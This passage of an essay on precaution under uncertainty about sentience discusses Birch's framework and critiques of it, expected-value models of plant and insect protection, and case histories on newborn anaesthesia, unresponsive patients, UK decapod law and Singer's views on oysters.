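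That works for a biopsychist who agrees that her view is speculative. But one who thinks she has strong philosophical arguments for it will object that Birch has counted only the kind of evidence her opponents use. Her objection is reasonable, because most of the evidence behind the five positions comes from the brains of humans, monkeys and rats. Researchers can learn which brain mechanisms matter in those animals by comparing conscious with unconscious brain activity, but they can't learn from this whether a being without a brain can feel.

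Lakhany is right that the framework isn't fully neutral. It depends on a judgment about what evidence is good enough for policy, which is a weaker commitment than saying that plants feel nothing. Any usable framework probably needs such a commitment, because a court that gave biopsychism equal standing would have to ask whether a donated kidney might suffer.

Birch also has a reply that doesn't depend on brains. Even someone certain that all cells feel would need to know what is good or bad for a lettuce before she could design a precaution, and she can't learn that from biopsychism alone. This is a reason to deny plants candidacy but not to leave them off the list of things to investigate, and a convinced biopsychist could reasonably argue for including them.

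On 1 December 2026, *Animal Sentience*, the journal where Lakhany's criticism appeared, listed 21 commentaries on Birch's précis of the book and no reply from him.

### Where speculation ends

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make a related point that doesn't rely on neutrality. They note that some scientists interpret the evidence as showing that plants and bacteria are sentient, and that a very liberal standard would count both as sentience candidates. Birch calls biopsychism speculative, but they ask why he doesn't say the same of theories that locate feeling in the midbrain. They think distinguishing informed speculation from credible evidence takes "a sensitive nose", and that Birch hasn't made his standard clear.

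One workable test is whether a theory has made predictions that could have failed. A theory that places feeling in the midbrain implies that some brain injuries should abolish feeling and others should spare it, and doctors can compare this with what happens to patients. Biopsychism makes no comparable prediction about plants, since its supporters haven't said what a plant without feelings would do differently. This test puts plants fairly clearly on the speculative side. It helps much less with insect larvae, where we have to decide how closely a half-formed structure must resemble one that may or may not matter for feeling. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's objection is therefore stronger against the boundary between candidates and priorities than against the exclusion of plants.

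Their complaint that calling for "caution" leaves unclear which error to avoid also applies to where the threshold is set. Birch sets it low because he thinks that treating a sentient being as an object usually does more harm than treating an object as sentient. They reply that nobody can know this without knowing how often each mistake happens and how bad it is, which depends on the disputed science. If a runaway trolley will hit either a neighbour or a colony of ten million ants, it isn't obvious which choice is cautious.

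Birch can say that clearing a low bar only starts a discussion, and that the four tests then cover the harm a precaution might do. A citizens' panel would surely save the neighbour. This is a good answer for beings that clear the bar. But the experts who set the bar must also decide which mistake they fear more, and they do so before the panel meets.

Żuradzki (2026), in *The varieties of precaution*, asks Birch to distinguish competing forms of risk aversion because they lead to different policies, as in the hedge spray example. They also affect where to set the threshold of evidence. Someone averse to bad outcomes will want a low threshold, so that few sentient beings go unprotected, while someone averse to making no difference will want a high one, so that people don't spend years protecting things that feel nothing. Someone who distrusts ill-founded probabilities will care most about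 having enough evidence to design a precaution. Birch lets the public decide how much risk is acceptable, but by then the experts' own attitudes to risk have already helped determine which beings the public will discuss.

Żuradzki also wants a separate justification in each area for giving priority to not overlooking sentience. This is easy to give for an unresponsive patient, who may be in agony and for whom pain relief is easy to provide. It would be hard for plants, since nobody can say what the protection would consist of or how much good it would do. A single low threshold for every kind of being obscures this difference until a panel considers proportionality. Experts could address this by stating, for each group of beings, which mistake they were trying to avoid and why.

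### Would protecting plants weaken protection for animals?

Harnad has a different reason for keeping plants below the threshold. In *Plant Sentience and the Precautionary Principle*, he observes that campaigners are using evidence of sentience to make the public care about the animals people kill for food, and are asking for the benefit of the doubt for less familiar species. He argues that if plants got it too, the distinction between what people may and may not harm would become pointless. Everyone has to eat something, so people would use the possible suffering of plants as an excuse to keep eating animals.

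That would be a bad excuse. Someone who gives a pig a 0.99 probability of sentience and a lettuce 0.02 has far more reason to worry about the pig, and learning that the lettuce might feel something is no reason to worry less about the pig. The expected value principle lets her give both some weight without treating them alike. Harnad's argument is stronger against a scheme with a single threshold, because everything above it gets the same label, "sentience candidate." A panel could still take the strength of the evidence into account, but headlines would probably report only that lettuces and pigs had the same legal status.

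The argument then depends on how people would react. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law prevents 1,000 units of expected suffering in animals each year, and that adding plants would prevent another 20. If the addition made the law look ridiculous, and this reduced the animal suffering it prevented by more than 2%, the change would do more harm than good. Harnad's worry therefore doesn't require a dramatic backlash, but he offers no evidence that there would be any backlash. Being careful with plants might instead make some people more careful with animals.

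Someone could raise a similar worry about insects, that protecting cockroaches would make people take the suffering of pigs less seriously. Harnad supports giving invertebrates the benefit of the doubt because they are much closer than plants to animals known to feel. He therefore treats plants differently mostly because they are so unlikely to feel, and the risk of weakening protection for animals strengthens his case only if that risk is real.

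Harnad also says that this ethical consideration influences his *belief* that plants aren't sentient. It shouldn't, because how a law affects pigs has no bearing on whether a plant feels anything.

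## When new evidence should change a rule

The lettuce-eater has to prune her hedge before scientists agree on whether plants are sentient, so her rule may turn out to be mistaken. Suppose the cost of the numbing spray has risen from 1 unit to 3, while pruning without it would still do 100 units of harm to a sentient hedge. At a credence of 0.02, the expected harm is 2 units, so she doesn't use the spray. But the break-even credence is now 0.03, close to her own.

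She can act on this rule today and still be ready to change it if she writes down what it rests on:

1. For now, she prunes without spraying.
2. She does this because she puts the probability that hedges are sentient below 0.03.
3. She will start spraying if two laboratories run the experiment with the divided roots and find that only injured plants favour the treated pot.

The evidence in the third line needs a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 to raise her credence from 0.02 to 0.03. If the spray cost 30 units, she would need a credence of 0.30, which would take a ratio of about 21. How strong the evidence must be to change her rule therefore depends on the cost of the precaution as well as on the biology.

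It's best to write down what will count as evidence before an experiment, because it's easy to find fault with an unwelcome result afterwards. Gagliano's team and Markel argued about stray light only after Markel's results were in. If they had agreed in advance how reliably untrained peas had to follow the light for the test to count, both sides would have found the outcome harder to dismiss.

She can't foresee every finding, and one that nobody imagined may matter more than the one she listed, so she shouldn't treat the list as binding. But if the experiment she named comes out positive and she decides that it doesn't count after all, she should be able to point to a flaw that would have bothered her just as much if the result had been negative.

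### Attention without belief

A written condition does little good if she never checks whether anyone has met it. Simon Knutsson and Christian Munthe describe a suitable attitude in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, though their subject is fish and invertebrates. They begin with the difficulty of getting from "this animal might be sentient" to any particular act. Someone who spares the insects on her crops may change insect populations in ways that cause more suffering overall. Someone who stops driving to see a relative, to avoid killing insects on the road, may damage the relationship. So they ask what sort of person one should be, and argue roughly as follows:

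1. If there are qualified scientific reasons to believe that certain beings can have bad experiences, a decent person would be disposed to notice those beings and consider their possible interests.
2. There are such reasons for certain fish and invertebrates.
3. People are sometimes in situations that affect these animals.
4. So people are sometimes in situations where a decent person would notice these animals and consider their possible interests.

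Such a person doesn't have to believe that a beetle feels anything. When she walks in a forest, she takes into account that she may be stepping on something that can suffer. Knutsson and Munthe leave open whether she should stay out of forests, but they endorse particular acts when these require little sacrifice, such as buying a synthetic tie instead of a silk one. They also give the example of Jeffrey Lockwood, who insisted that his students take a few extra minutes to anaesthetise insects before potentially painful experiments.

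The obvious objection is that asking people to be attentive doesn't tell them what to do. Two cooks might both stop to consider the crab, and then one might stun it while the other drops it into boiling water. If attentiveness is all we ask, both have complied, and the second may even feel excused by having thought about it. Knutsson and Munthe admit that their account gives less specific guidance than a rule about acts, and offer it as an addition to such rules. They expect a change of character to change behaviour over time, but can't predict how. That is a fair reply, but it means the attitude can't replace rules about acts.

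It also isn't clear that the virtue extends to plants, because the first premise requires qualified scientific reasons, and experiments on plants so far hardly provide them. By this argument, a decent person needn't consider the possible interests of every plant. She could still follow the research and check whether it meets the condition she wrote down.

### Gradual rules and thresholds

Her own rule can change gradually. If she accepts any precaution that is less trouble than the expected harm, she will put up with up to 2 units of trouble for the hedge at a credence of 0.02, 3 units at 0.03 and 10 units at 0.10. A weak study changes her credence slightly, so it changes what she is willing to do only slightly. In *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, Ng (2017) defends this kind of rule. He thinks precaution is best justified as a way to maximise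 expected net welfare, so there should be more of it where the benefits are high compared with the costs.

Laws more often switch at a threshold. An inspector can check whether a restaurant stunned its lobsters, but not whether the cook took 2 units of care. However, a threshold doesn't help us choose between beings on the same side of it, as with the dog and the fern in the burning house. *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience* (Shriver, 2020) recommends thresholds for giving animals basic protection, and probabilities for decisions that weigh one group against another. This division seems sensible.

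Thresholds also work poorly when the credence is close to the cutoff. Suppose a law requires commercial growers to spray their hedges whenever the official credence is above 0.03, and the credence is currently 0.025. One weak study appears each year, multiplying the odds by 1.5 if it is positive and dividing them by 1.5 if it is negative.

| Study | Credence afterwards | Single threshold at 0.03 | Start above 0.03, stop below 0.015 |
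|---|---|---|---|
| First, positive | 0.037 | Start spraying | Start spraying |
| Second, negative | 0.025 | Stop | Carry on |
| Third, positive | 0.037 | Start again | Carry on |
| Fourth, negative | 0.025 | Stop again | Carry on |

After four years, credence in plant sentience is back where it began. Over that period, growers change their practice four times under the single threshold and once under the wider margin.

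The margin makes each grower waste half a unit in both the second and fourth years, when the expected harm is 2.5 units and the spray costs 3. In return for losing 1 unit in total, she avoids three changes of practice, so the margin is worth having if each change would cost her more than a third of a unit in new equipment and training. But if the credence settled at 0.016, the law would make her waste 1.4 units a year for as long as it stayed there.

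Scheduled reviews can also steady the rule. If the government looks at the evidence only every five years, weak studies that point in opposite directions have time to cancel out. But the schedule also delays the response to strong evidence. Suppose a discovery raises the credence to 0.5. Spraying would then prevent 50 units of expected harm a year at a cost of 3, so each year of waiting loses 47 units per hedge. If the discovery is equally likely to come at any point in the cycle, the average wait is two and a half years, and the average loss is nearly 120 units per hedge.

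Birch would have governments revisit decisions periodically and whenever significant new evidence emerges. The second condition covers dramatic discoveries, but somebody has to decide what counts as significant, and an industry and its critics will disagree about that once they have seen the result. A government could set the criteria beforehand, for example by promising an early review if two independent laboratories report the same finding. The need for repeated revision is also one of Birch's reasons for not using referendums, which are expensive and would require the whole electorate to absorb complicated new science each time.

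Some threshold rules have the opposite fault and are too hard to reverse. Under Birch's 2017 proposal, one statistically significant experiment on one species was enough to protect a whole order of animals. Adamo (2017), in *The "Precautionary Principle"*, objected that such a rule is hard to use without guidelines for assessing the evidence, and that extending a result from a single species to its whole order is problematic. Chance alone can also trigger the rule. If 20 laboratories each test for an indicator that is absent, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability that at least one of them reports it is about 64%. Null results from the other laboratories wouldn't reverse the protection, because the rule requires only one positive result, so somebody would have to discredit the original experiment.

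### Should protection be as easy to withdraw as to grant?

Under the wider margin in the table, growers start spraying when the credence reaches 0.03 but don't stop until it falls to 0.015. They could reasonably complain about this, because at a credence of 0.02 the case for spraying is only as strong as it was before the law existed, when it wasn't strong enough to require spraying. They would be paying to spray only because a positive study happened to come out before a negative one.

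Needless protection also has a lasting cost. If hedges feel nothing, a grower who sprays for 30 years has spent 90 units without helping anyone, and that money could have helped crabs. Knutsson and Munthe say the same of precaution in general, which they write "cuts both ways". And if mistaken protections are easy to add and hard to remove, they will accumulate, even if each was reasonable when lawmakers introduced it.

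The usual reason for making withdrawal harder is that suffering, such as that of a crab boiled alive, cannot be undone or compensated, whereas a government can compensate growers for a rule that proves pointless. Shriver grants that the fishing industry could call its economic losses serious, but shares Sebo's view that treating a sentient being as insentient is generally worse than the reverse mistake.

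That is probably true of crabs. But the calculation already includes it, because the harm to a sentient hedge is set at 100 units and the spray at 3. If the badness of suffering is the reason for the figure of 100, using it again to lower the credence at which protection ends would count it twice.

Irreversibility gives people an additional reason to wait when they expect to learn more. Suppose the lettuce-eater would gain 3 units from felling an old oak, and felling it would do 100 units of harm to the oak if it is sentient. At a credence of 0.02, felling it now has an expected value of 3 − 0.02 × 100 = 1 unit. Now suppose that a perfect test for sentience in oaks will be ready next year, and that she would lose half a unit by waiting. If she waits, there is a 98% chance that the test will show the oak isn't sentient and she can fell it, so the expected value is 0.98 × 3 − 0.5, or about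 2.4 units. She should wait, even though felling the oak now is better than never felling it. If no test were coming, she would lose half a unit by waiting and gain nothing from it.

Protections can also be hard to reverse. A grower who stops spraying can start again next spring, but a farm that closes because of a ban may never reopen. If better evidence is on its way, that is a reason to delay a ban as well as to delay felling trees.

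A better argument for asymmetry concerns how reliable people's judgements are. Birch argues that decision makers have often overlooked serious risks because they were too sure that a being felt nothing. Gaps in the evidence also tend to close. Shriver reports that the philosopher Gary Varner surveyed the evidence on which animals are sentient, and that in the two years before Colin Allen published a critique, scientists discovered nociceptors in several more species. So officials who announce that the evidence for an animal's sentience has collapsed deserve a bit more suspicion than officials who announce that it has improved.

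This argument has limits. If the lettuce-eater expects the evidence for some animal's sentience to keep improving, she should raise her credence now, and after that she has no reason to lean further in that direction. The track record also comes from people and animals, so it may not be good evidence about plants.

On balance, the same credence in sentience should carry the same weight whether it supports adding a protection or removing one. A modest margin before changing a rule is justified because repeated changes disrupt people's practices, and perhaps because convenient conclusions deserve distrust. The margin should vary by area, and Żuradzki's request for a separate justification in each area applies here too. Withdrawing pain relief from an unresponsive patient because of one negative scan would save almost nothing, whereas a pointless rule about hedges could burden millions of gardeners.

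### What research is worth

So far, the studies have appeared without the lettuce-eater paying for them. She could also pay for one, and whether she should depends on how much the result would improve her choice. Her credence is 0.02, the possible harm is 100 and the spray costs 3.

- If she does nothing, she loses 0.02 × 100 = 2 units in expectation, counting the hedge's losses as her own.
- If she sprays at once, she loses 3.
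- If a perfect test is available, she sprays only when the hedge turns out to be sentient, and loses 0.02 × 3 = 0.06.

Real tests sometimes give wrong results. For example, a sentient plant passes the test described earlier with probability 0.6 (the test's sensitivity), and a non-sentient plant passes it with probability 0.2 (the false positive rate).

1. The hedge passes with probability 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.208. She then sprays, which costs 0.208 × 3, or about 0.62 units in expectation.
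2. With probability 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, the hedge is sentient but fails. She doesn't spray, and the expected loss is 0.008 × 100 = 0.8.
3. Her total expected loss is about 1.42.

Without a test, the best she could do was lose 2 units, so the perfect test is worth 1.94 units to her and the imperfect one about 0.58.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general result behind this. As Torsell (2024) states it in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. In the hedge example, the lettuce-eater could run the test and do nothing whatever it showed, which would lose her the same 2 units as before. So a free test can't leave her worse off in expectation, and it leaves her better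 off if some result would give her good reason to act differently.

That last condition matters a great deal. The table shows the expected loss at different credences, assuming the imperfect test is free and she makes the best use of it.

| Credence | Do nothing | Spray at once | Test first | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 3 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3 | 2.66 | 0.34 |
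| 0.10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If her credence starts at 0.005, even a pass would raise it only to about 0.015, so she wouldn't spray. If it starts at 0.10, even a failure would lower it only to about 0.05, so she would spray. The test can change her decision only if she starts between about 0.01 and 0.06. This may be one reason people disagree about whether plant sentience is worth studying, since the same experiment could change what someone does if she starts at 0.02 but not if she starts at 0.005.

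Research is better than immediate precaution when the expected loss after the test, plus the burden of the test and any extra harm during the wait, is less than the burden of the precaution. For the lettuce-eater at 0.02, testing is better than spraying if the test's burden is less than about 1.58 units. But doing nothing was already better for her than spraying, and testing is better than doing nothing only if its burden is less than 0.58 units.

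At 0.05, the answer depends on how long the test takes. If she prunes every year and the result is a year away, leaving the hedge unsprayed has an expected loss of 5 units, while spraying it costs 3. She should therefore spray while she waits, though she may be able to stop once the result is in.

The imperfect test isn't worth 5 units to one gardener. But if a thousand gardeners with the same figures could use the result, it would be worth about 576 units to them in total. Research can therefore be worth funding jointly even when no one would benefit enough to fund it alone.

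Good's result assumes that a person has a single credence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, on the plausible decision theories for people with imprecise credences, the theorem no longer holds, so free evidence isn't always worth having. Someone has an imprecise credence if, for example, she can say only that it lies between 0.005 and 0.02. This limits the argument, since nobody's credence about plants is very precise. But it would be a strange coincidence if the limit applied exactly in the cases where someone stood to lose money by finding out.

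### Deliberate ignorance and who should pay

A company may have good financial reasons not to find out whether its animals can suffer. Suppose an insect farm faces the same figures, with a more humane way of killing larvae in place of the spray. The company pays for the precaution, while any suffering falls on the larvae. It spends nothing if it never tests them, but a test has a 20.8% chance of a result that commits it to spending 3 units. Even a free test therefore costs the company about 0.62 units in expectation, although the test is worth 0.58 units once the larvae's possible suffering is counted. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the company's calculation leaves out that suffering, which is most of what is at stake.

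Birch warns against allowing "the deliberate cultivation of pockets of ignorance", and insect larvae are his main example. A mealworm goes through between nine and twenty-four larval stages and a black soldier fly through six, and their brains develop throughout. Scientists know almost nothing about when feeling might begin during this development. Larvae are more likely to be sentient at later stages than at earlier ones, but farms shouldn't necessarily kill them as young as possible, because younger larvae are smaller and producing the same amount of protein would take many more of them.

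He proposes that the industry pay for the missing research, as drug companies pay for safety trials. The producer would then bear the burden of proof. If the farm had to use the humane method until research showed the method was unnecessary, it would already be paying 3 units, and a test would cut its expected cost to 0.62. The farm should then be willing to pay up to 2.38 units for a test it would previously have refused even for free.

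The company would, however, prefer a test that larvae were bound to fail. Birch therefore wants the licensing authority, not the company, to choose the independent experts who write the code of practice. The company would have to give them full access to its methods and accept the changes they required. Birch has heard people in the shellfish industry defend some breeders' practice of cutting off shrimps' eyestalks by saying there is no proof that it causes suffering. Experts chosen by the industry might well accept that standard of proof.

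Companies will object that a new code could cost tens of thousands to commission, and that farms will move to countries with weaker rules. Birch replies that governments should encourage innovation selectively and needn't mind discouraging the kinds that put animals at serious risk. This answers the complaint about innovation better than the one about farms moving abroad, because larvae are no better off if they are killed badly in another country.

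This scheme doesn't cover plants, and lettuce growers haven't hidden anything. The divided-root experiment will probably need money from a public fund or from the people who would change what they do because of the result. Before paying, the funders should ask the researchers what change each result would lead to.

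## How rules about infants, patients, crabs and molluscs were revised

People rarely specify in advance what would change their minds about who can suffer. Doctors, lawmakers and philosophers have still revised their rules, though often only partly because of new evidence about sentience.

### Newborn babies

Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a 1980s report on surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that should close on its own soon after birth. In that report, 77% of the newborns received a muscle relaxant either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. Muscle relaxants don't relieve pain. They paralyse the patient, so a baby's stillness during surgery was not evidence that it felt no pain.

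Accounts of the doctors' reasons differ. According to *Frontiers in Pain Research*, they believed that newborns' nerves were too undeveloped for pain and that anaesthetics were toxic to the heart. *Fetal Pain* attributes the practice to concern about the risks of opiates, such as morphine, rather than to evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. These reasons are hard to separate now, because a doctor who fears that a drug will kill a baby also has a motive to believe that the baby doesn't need it.

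Fear of the anaesthetic's dangers could by itself have led surgeons to withhold it from newborns. Suppose a surgeon put the probability that a newborn would feel pain during an operation at 0.05, and the harm at 100 units if it did. The expected harm of operating without an anaesthetic was then 5 units. If he put the drug's dangers at 20 units, he would withhold it until he raised the probability of pain above 0.20 or lowered his estimate of the drug's dangers below 5 units.

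Kanwaljeet Anand, a children's anaesthetist, and his colleagues first measured hormonal and metabolic changes in 29 newborns having surgery. The changes were larger than in adults but much shorter. Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green then ran a trial, published as *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). All sixteen premature babies in the trial received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant for the ductus operation. Eight, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opiate, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

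The babies who did not receive fentanyl had significantly raised levels of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol for up to 24 hours after surgery. Those who received it needed less ventilator support afterwards and had fewer problems with their circulation and metabolism.

This is weaker evidence of pain than its fame might suggest. Adults who are unconscious under a general anaesthetic can also release stress hormones during an operation, so the hormones could be a sign of nociception without felt pain. The trial did more to change doctors' view of the risks of anaesthesia. They had thought fentanyl was dangerous, but the babies who received it did better. If an anaesthetic improves a baby's recovery, a surgeon should use it even if he is certain that the baby feels nothing, so the new rule no longer depended on the disputed premise that babies feel pain.

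However, eight babies are too few to show that a drug is safe. Even if fentanyl killed one baby in 20, all eight would survive about 66% of the time. Anand's group also tested halothane, an anaesthetic gas, in *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses* (1988). Among the trial's 36 newborns, 27 of them full-term, those who received halothane had lower peak levels of the same three hormones.

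Anand and Hickey's 1987 review covered feeling in more depth, describing the mechanisms by which babies might feel pain. It also brought together evidence that newborns have substantial stress responses to harmful procedures, and that fewer became ill or died when doctors gave them adequate anaesthesia.

*Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* compares two surveys of children's anaesthetists in the UK and Ireland. In the earlier one, up to 13% said that newborns did not feel pain. Seven years later, in a survey published in 1996, nobody did. The earlier survey took place a year or two after the fentanyl trial, so it can't show what anaesthetists believed before the trial. Most of them already accepted newborn pain when they were first surveyed, which fits the suggestion that fear of the drugs had been a large part of the problem.

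Personal stories also helped bring about the change, and Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, gives them as much importance as research. One concerned Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. His mother, Jill Lawson, made the case public. Her account gave doctors no new information about babies' nerves, but it made the question of babies' pain much harder to ignore.

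Practice changed more slowly than opinion. *New techniques, new challenges* describes clinicians as slow to adopt the findings. The survey of health workers in Nigerian newborn units shows one way this can happen. All of them said that newborns feel pain, but many did not apply this to procedures they did every day. Fewer than 20% of the doctors thought that taking blood from a vein or suctioning was painful, and only 32% thought a heel prick was.

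### Kate Bainbridge

Birch opens *The Edge of Sentience* with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who, unlike newborns who had undergone surgery, could eventually describe what her doctors had done to her. At 26, she contracted an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months, though she still slept and woke. Doctors inserted a breathing tube through her neck and a feeding tube, and nobody explained either to her because they presumed she was unconscious.

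She later recovered enough to communicate through a keyboard. She reported that she had been frightened, especially when staff used suction through her mouth, and that she had tried to hold her breath "to get away from all the pain". No one had told her about the feeding tube, so she had wondered why she didn't eat.

Her testimony is far better evidence than anyone has about crabs. Memories can be wrong, but it would be hard to explain why someone who had felt nothing would remember trying to escape the pain of suction. Her testimony also shows what was wrong with relying on responses. A patient who feels pain but can't control her muscles will often fail a test of responsiveness, and a doctor who has already decided that she is unconscious may mistake any response she does make for a reflex.

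A single case can disprove the rule that unresponsive patients feel nothing, but it can't show how many of them feel something. Birch thinks doctors can act without knowing that number. He proposes that they interpret any sign of pain in an unresponsive patient as they would in a conscious one, and give pain relief. He also proposes that they make every important clinical decision on the assumption that there is a realistic possibility the patient can feel, without inferring that she is likely to recover.

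Giving pain relief has few drawbacks. The second proposal has harder consequences, because treating a patient as possibly sentient isn't always a reason to keep her alive. When doctors let such a patient die, they usually withdraw artificial food and water, which may be a bad way to die if she can feel. Birch therefore wants more humane methods. At the least, he thinks doctors who have decided to withdraw food and water should be able to give large doses of sedatives or painkillers without risking punishment.

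Wilson and Gracey described Bainbridge's case in 2001, but in 2024 Birch was still presenting these measures as proposals for debate. Doctors had an anaesthetic that improved babies' recovery, so little disagreement remained. Researchers have made no comparable discovery for unresponsive patients, and decisions about these patients also involve disputes over when people may let someone die.

### Crabs, lobsters and octopuses in UK law

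The UK's main animal welfare law, the Animal Welfare Act 2006, protects only vertebrates, though ministers can extend it to invertebrates. In 2021 Birch and colleagues recommended that lawmakers count all cephalopods and decapods as animals under that Act and include them in any future law on sentience.

The government followed the second recommendation quickly. In November 2021, Lord Benyon proposed an amendment adding both groups to the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* (2021), which was already before Parliament. The bill became law on 28 April 2022. It covers every decapod, even the penaeid shrimps, for which the review had found hardly any evidence.

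The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* does much less than its title might suggest. It works as follows:

1. The government must maintain an Animal Sentience Committee.
2. The committee may report on whether the government is giving "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings.
3. It may recommend changes, but these must respect laws and customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.
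4. The minister must put a response before Parliament within three months, not counting long breaks in its sittings.

The minister can respond by rejecting the recommendations. A cook who boils a crab alive doesn't break this Act, because its duties fall on the government.

The Act also makes it easier to add invertebrates than to remove them. Ministers can add more by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve, but they have no power to remove an animal. If later research showed that shrimps feel nothing, Parliament would have to pass another Act to take them out. Ministers can't add plants by regulation, because the power covers only invertebrates.

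Parliament has still not acted on the other recommendation, and protection varies from law to law.

| Law | Octopuses and squid | Crabs and lobsters |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Covered | Covered |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Covered | Not covered |
| Regulations on welfare at the time of killing | Covered | Covered |

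In January 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee, which the Act had created, called these gaps "unjustifiable on scientific grounds" in its letter *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*. For example, a researcher can give a crab painful shocks without a licence, an ethical review or any training in handling crabs. Some older definitions have odd results. The law on zoos covers every many-celled organism that isn't a plant or a fungus. The law on veterinary surgery leaves out fish, so people who aren't vets can anaesthetise farmed fish every week.

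The committee also says that all sentient animals should receive equivalent protection, whatever people use them for. Science alone can't establish that. Lawmakers could accept that crabs feel and still require different precautions in different settings, because a precaution that is cheap in a laboratory might be very expensive on a fishing boat. But they would have to give such a reason for the difference, and the current gaps in protection exist mostly because lawmakers wrote the older laws before they had considered crabs.

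The Home Office has slowly begun to address the gap in research. In Reynolds (2026), *Regulation of decapods*, an official describes a phased plan that starts with industry-led welfare standards and voluntary reporting. Ministers would consider making crabs "protected animals" under the 1986 Act only after further guidance and technical advice. The stated purpose is to allow time to build evidence and expertise, which is reasonable for questions such as how to kill a shrimp humanely. It is a weaker reason for delaying ethical review, because a reviewer can already ask whether an experiment needs to shock a crab at all.

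### Boiling crabs alive

The argument over boiling crabs alive has the same structure as the lettuce-eater's reasoning about plants. Its principle is already in the regulations on killing, which forbid people to cause invertebrates avoidable pain, distress or suffering. Its factual premise is that a boiling crab suffers. If that is true, and cooks have a practical alternative, they may not boil crabs alive.

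In July 2026 campaigners used this argument in a letter to the Welsh government, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) reports. The Animal Law Foundation and others pointed out that the 2022 Act recognises decapods as sentient, and that the 2021 review had identified quicker ways of killing them. A competent person can split a lobster lengthwise in no more than 10 seconds, while boiling can take several minutes to kill it. The campaigners concluded that boiling crustaceans alive is already unlawful and that ministers needed only to say so.

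A restaurant's lawyer could reply that the 2022 Act defines "animal" only for its own purpose of specifying whose welfare a committee should consider. That would weaken the appeal to the Act but not the rest of the argument. Even before 2022, the regulations on killing applied to invertebrates, so a court could decide from the scientific evidence whether boiling causes avoidable suffering. Birch similarly thinks it would be proportionate to ban slaughter methods that needlessly risk prolonging an animal's suffering, such as boiling without stunning.

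Ministers have accepted the conclusion in principle. In December 2025 the UK government's *Animal welfare strategy for England* promised guidance on lawful ways of killing decapods, including a statement that live boiling "is not an acceptable killing method", but gave no date. That month, a minister said there were no plans to stop shops selling live crustaceans to the public, according to Parallel Parliament's *Shellfish* (2025). People who take a live lobster home may not know how to kill it except by boiling it. In March 2026 the same minister told Parliament that the guidance was "under development", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cephalopods and Shellfish* (2026), and in July it was still only a commitment.

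The shellfish industry is also waiting for the guidance. In its *Crustacean welfare statement* (2026), the Shellfish Association of Great Britain promises an update once the guidance appears. The association lists only New Zealand, Switzerland, Austria and Norway as having nationwide controls on crustacean welfare. The Animal Welfare Committee (2026), which advises the government, included a review of decapod welfare from catching onwards among the later projects in its November 2026 workplan.

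A law recognising that crabs feel came about five months after the review, but guidance on how to kill them had still not appeared after more than four and a half years. Recognition was easy because it required the government only to consider crabs. Guidance is harder because it affects what people do in kitchens, and someone has to decide which methods are acceptable and who will check.

On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals wrote to ministers asking them to close the gaps between the laws and set up a clear process for reviewing new evidence. Veit (2026) reproduces the letter in *Breaking News*. The signatories welcome the power to add animals to the 2022 Act but point out that no standing process determines when ministers should use it. This matters most for insects, which companies already farm for food and animal feed. Without a process, a new group of animals may have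 to wait until somebody happens to commission a review while a suitable bill is going through Parliament, as happened with crabs.

### Peter Singer and the oyster

The philosopher Peter Singer has changed his rule about oysters more than once, although researchers had learned little new about oysters in between. In the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that people should give equal consideration to the interests of every being that can suffer. He suggested that "somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster" was as good a place as any to draw the line. For some time afterwards he occasionally ate oysters, scallops and mussels, but was otherwise vegetarian.

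In the 1990 edition he withdrew this permission. He still wasn't confident that these animals feel pain, but he now thought that people could be no more confident that they don't. He added that a meal of oysters or mussels involves many animals, and that it is very easy to eat something else.

This was a change in how he dealt with doubt. His reasons fit the rule for precautions if the rule also accounts for the number of animals. Suppose that killing an oyster would do it 10 units of harm if it could feel, and that ordering a different dish would be 1 unit worse for the diner. The break-even credence that oysters can feel is then 0.10 for one oyster and 1/120, or about 0.008, for a dozen. Someone with a credence of 0.02 could therefore accept one oyster but should turn down a dozen.

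Singer later changed his mind again. In a 2010 *Slate* article defending eating oysters, the writer Christopher Cox quoted an email in which Singer said he had gone back and forth on the question. Singer thought there was perhaps "a scintilla more doubt" about oysters than about plants, but that pain in oysters was extremely improbable. Unless new evidence appeared, he saw no good reason to avoid sustainably farmed oysters. By the time he published a new version of the book in 2023, as *Animal Liberation Now*, he was eating bivalves again.

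Singer's changes of position were consistent in that his principle stayed the same and each version of the rule is reasonable for some credence. With the figures above, his credence would only have to drop from slightly over 0.008 to slightly under it to change the rule. But oysters are close to the line for almost anyone who shares his principle, so a small change in a guess can reverse the verdict. Singer also said that evidence of a capacity for pain in oysters would change his mind, while most people don't say what would change theirs. Squid and octopuses are also molluscs, but they were never this close to the line. Singer regarded the octopus as an exception because it is so much more complex than an oyster.

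### Do people update when they learn about animal minds?

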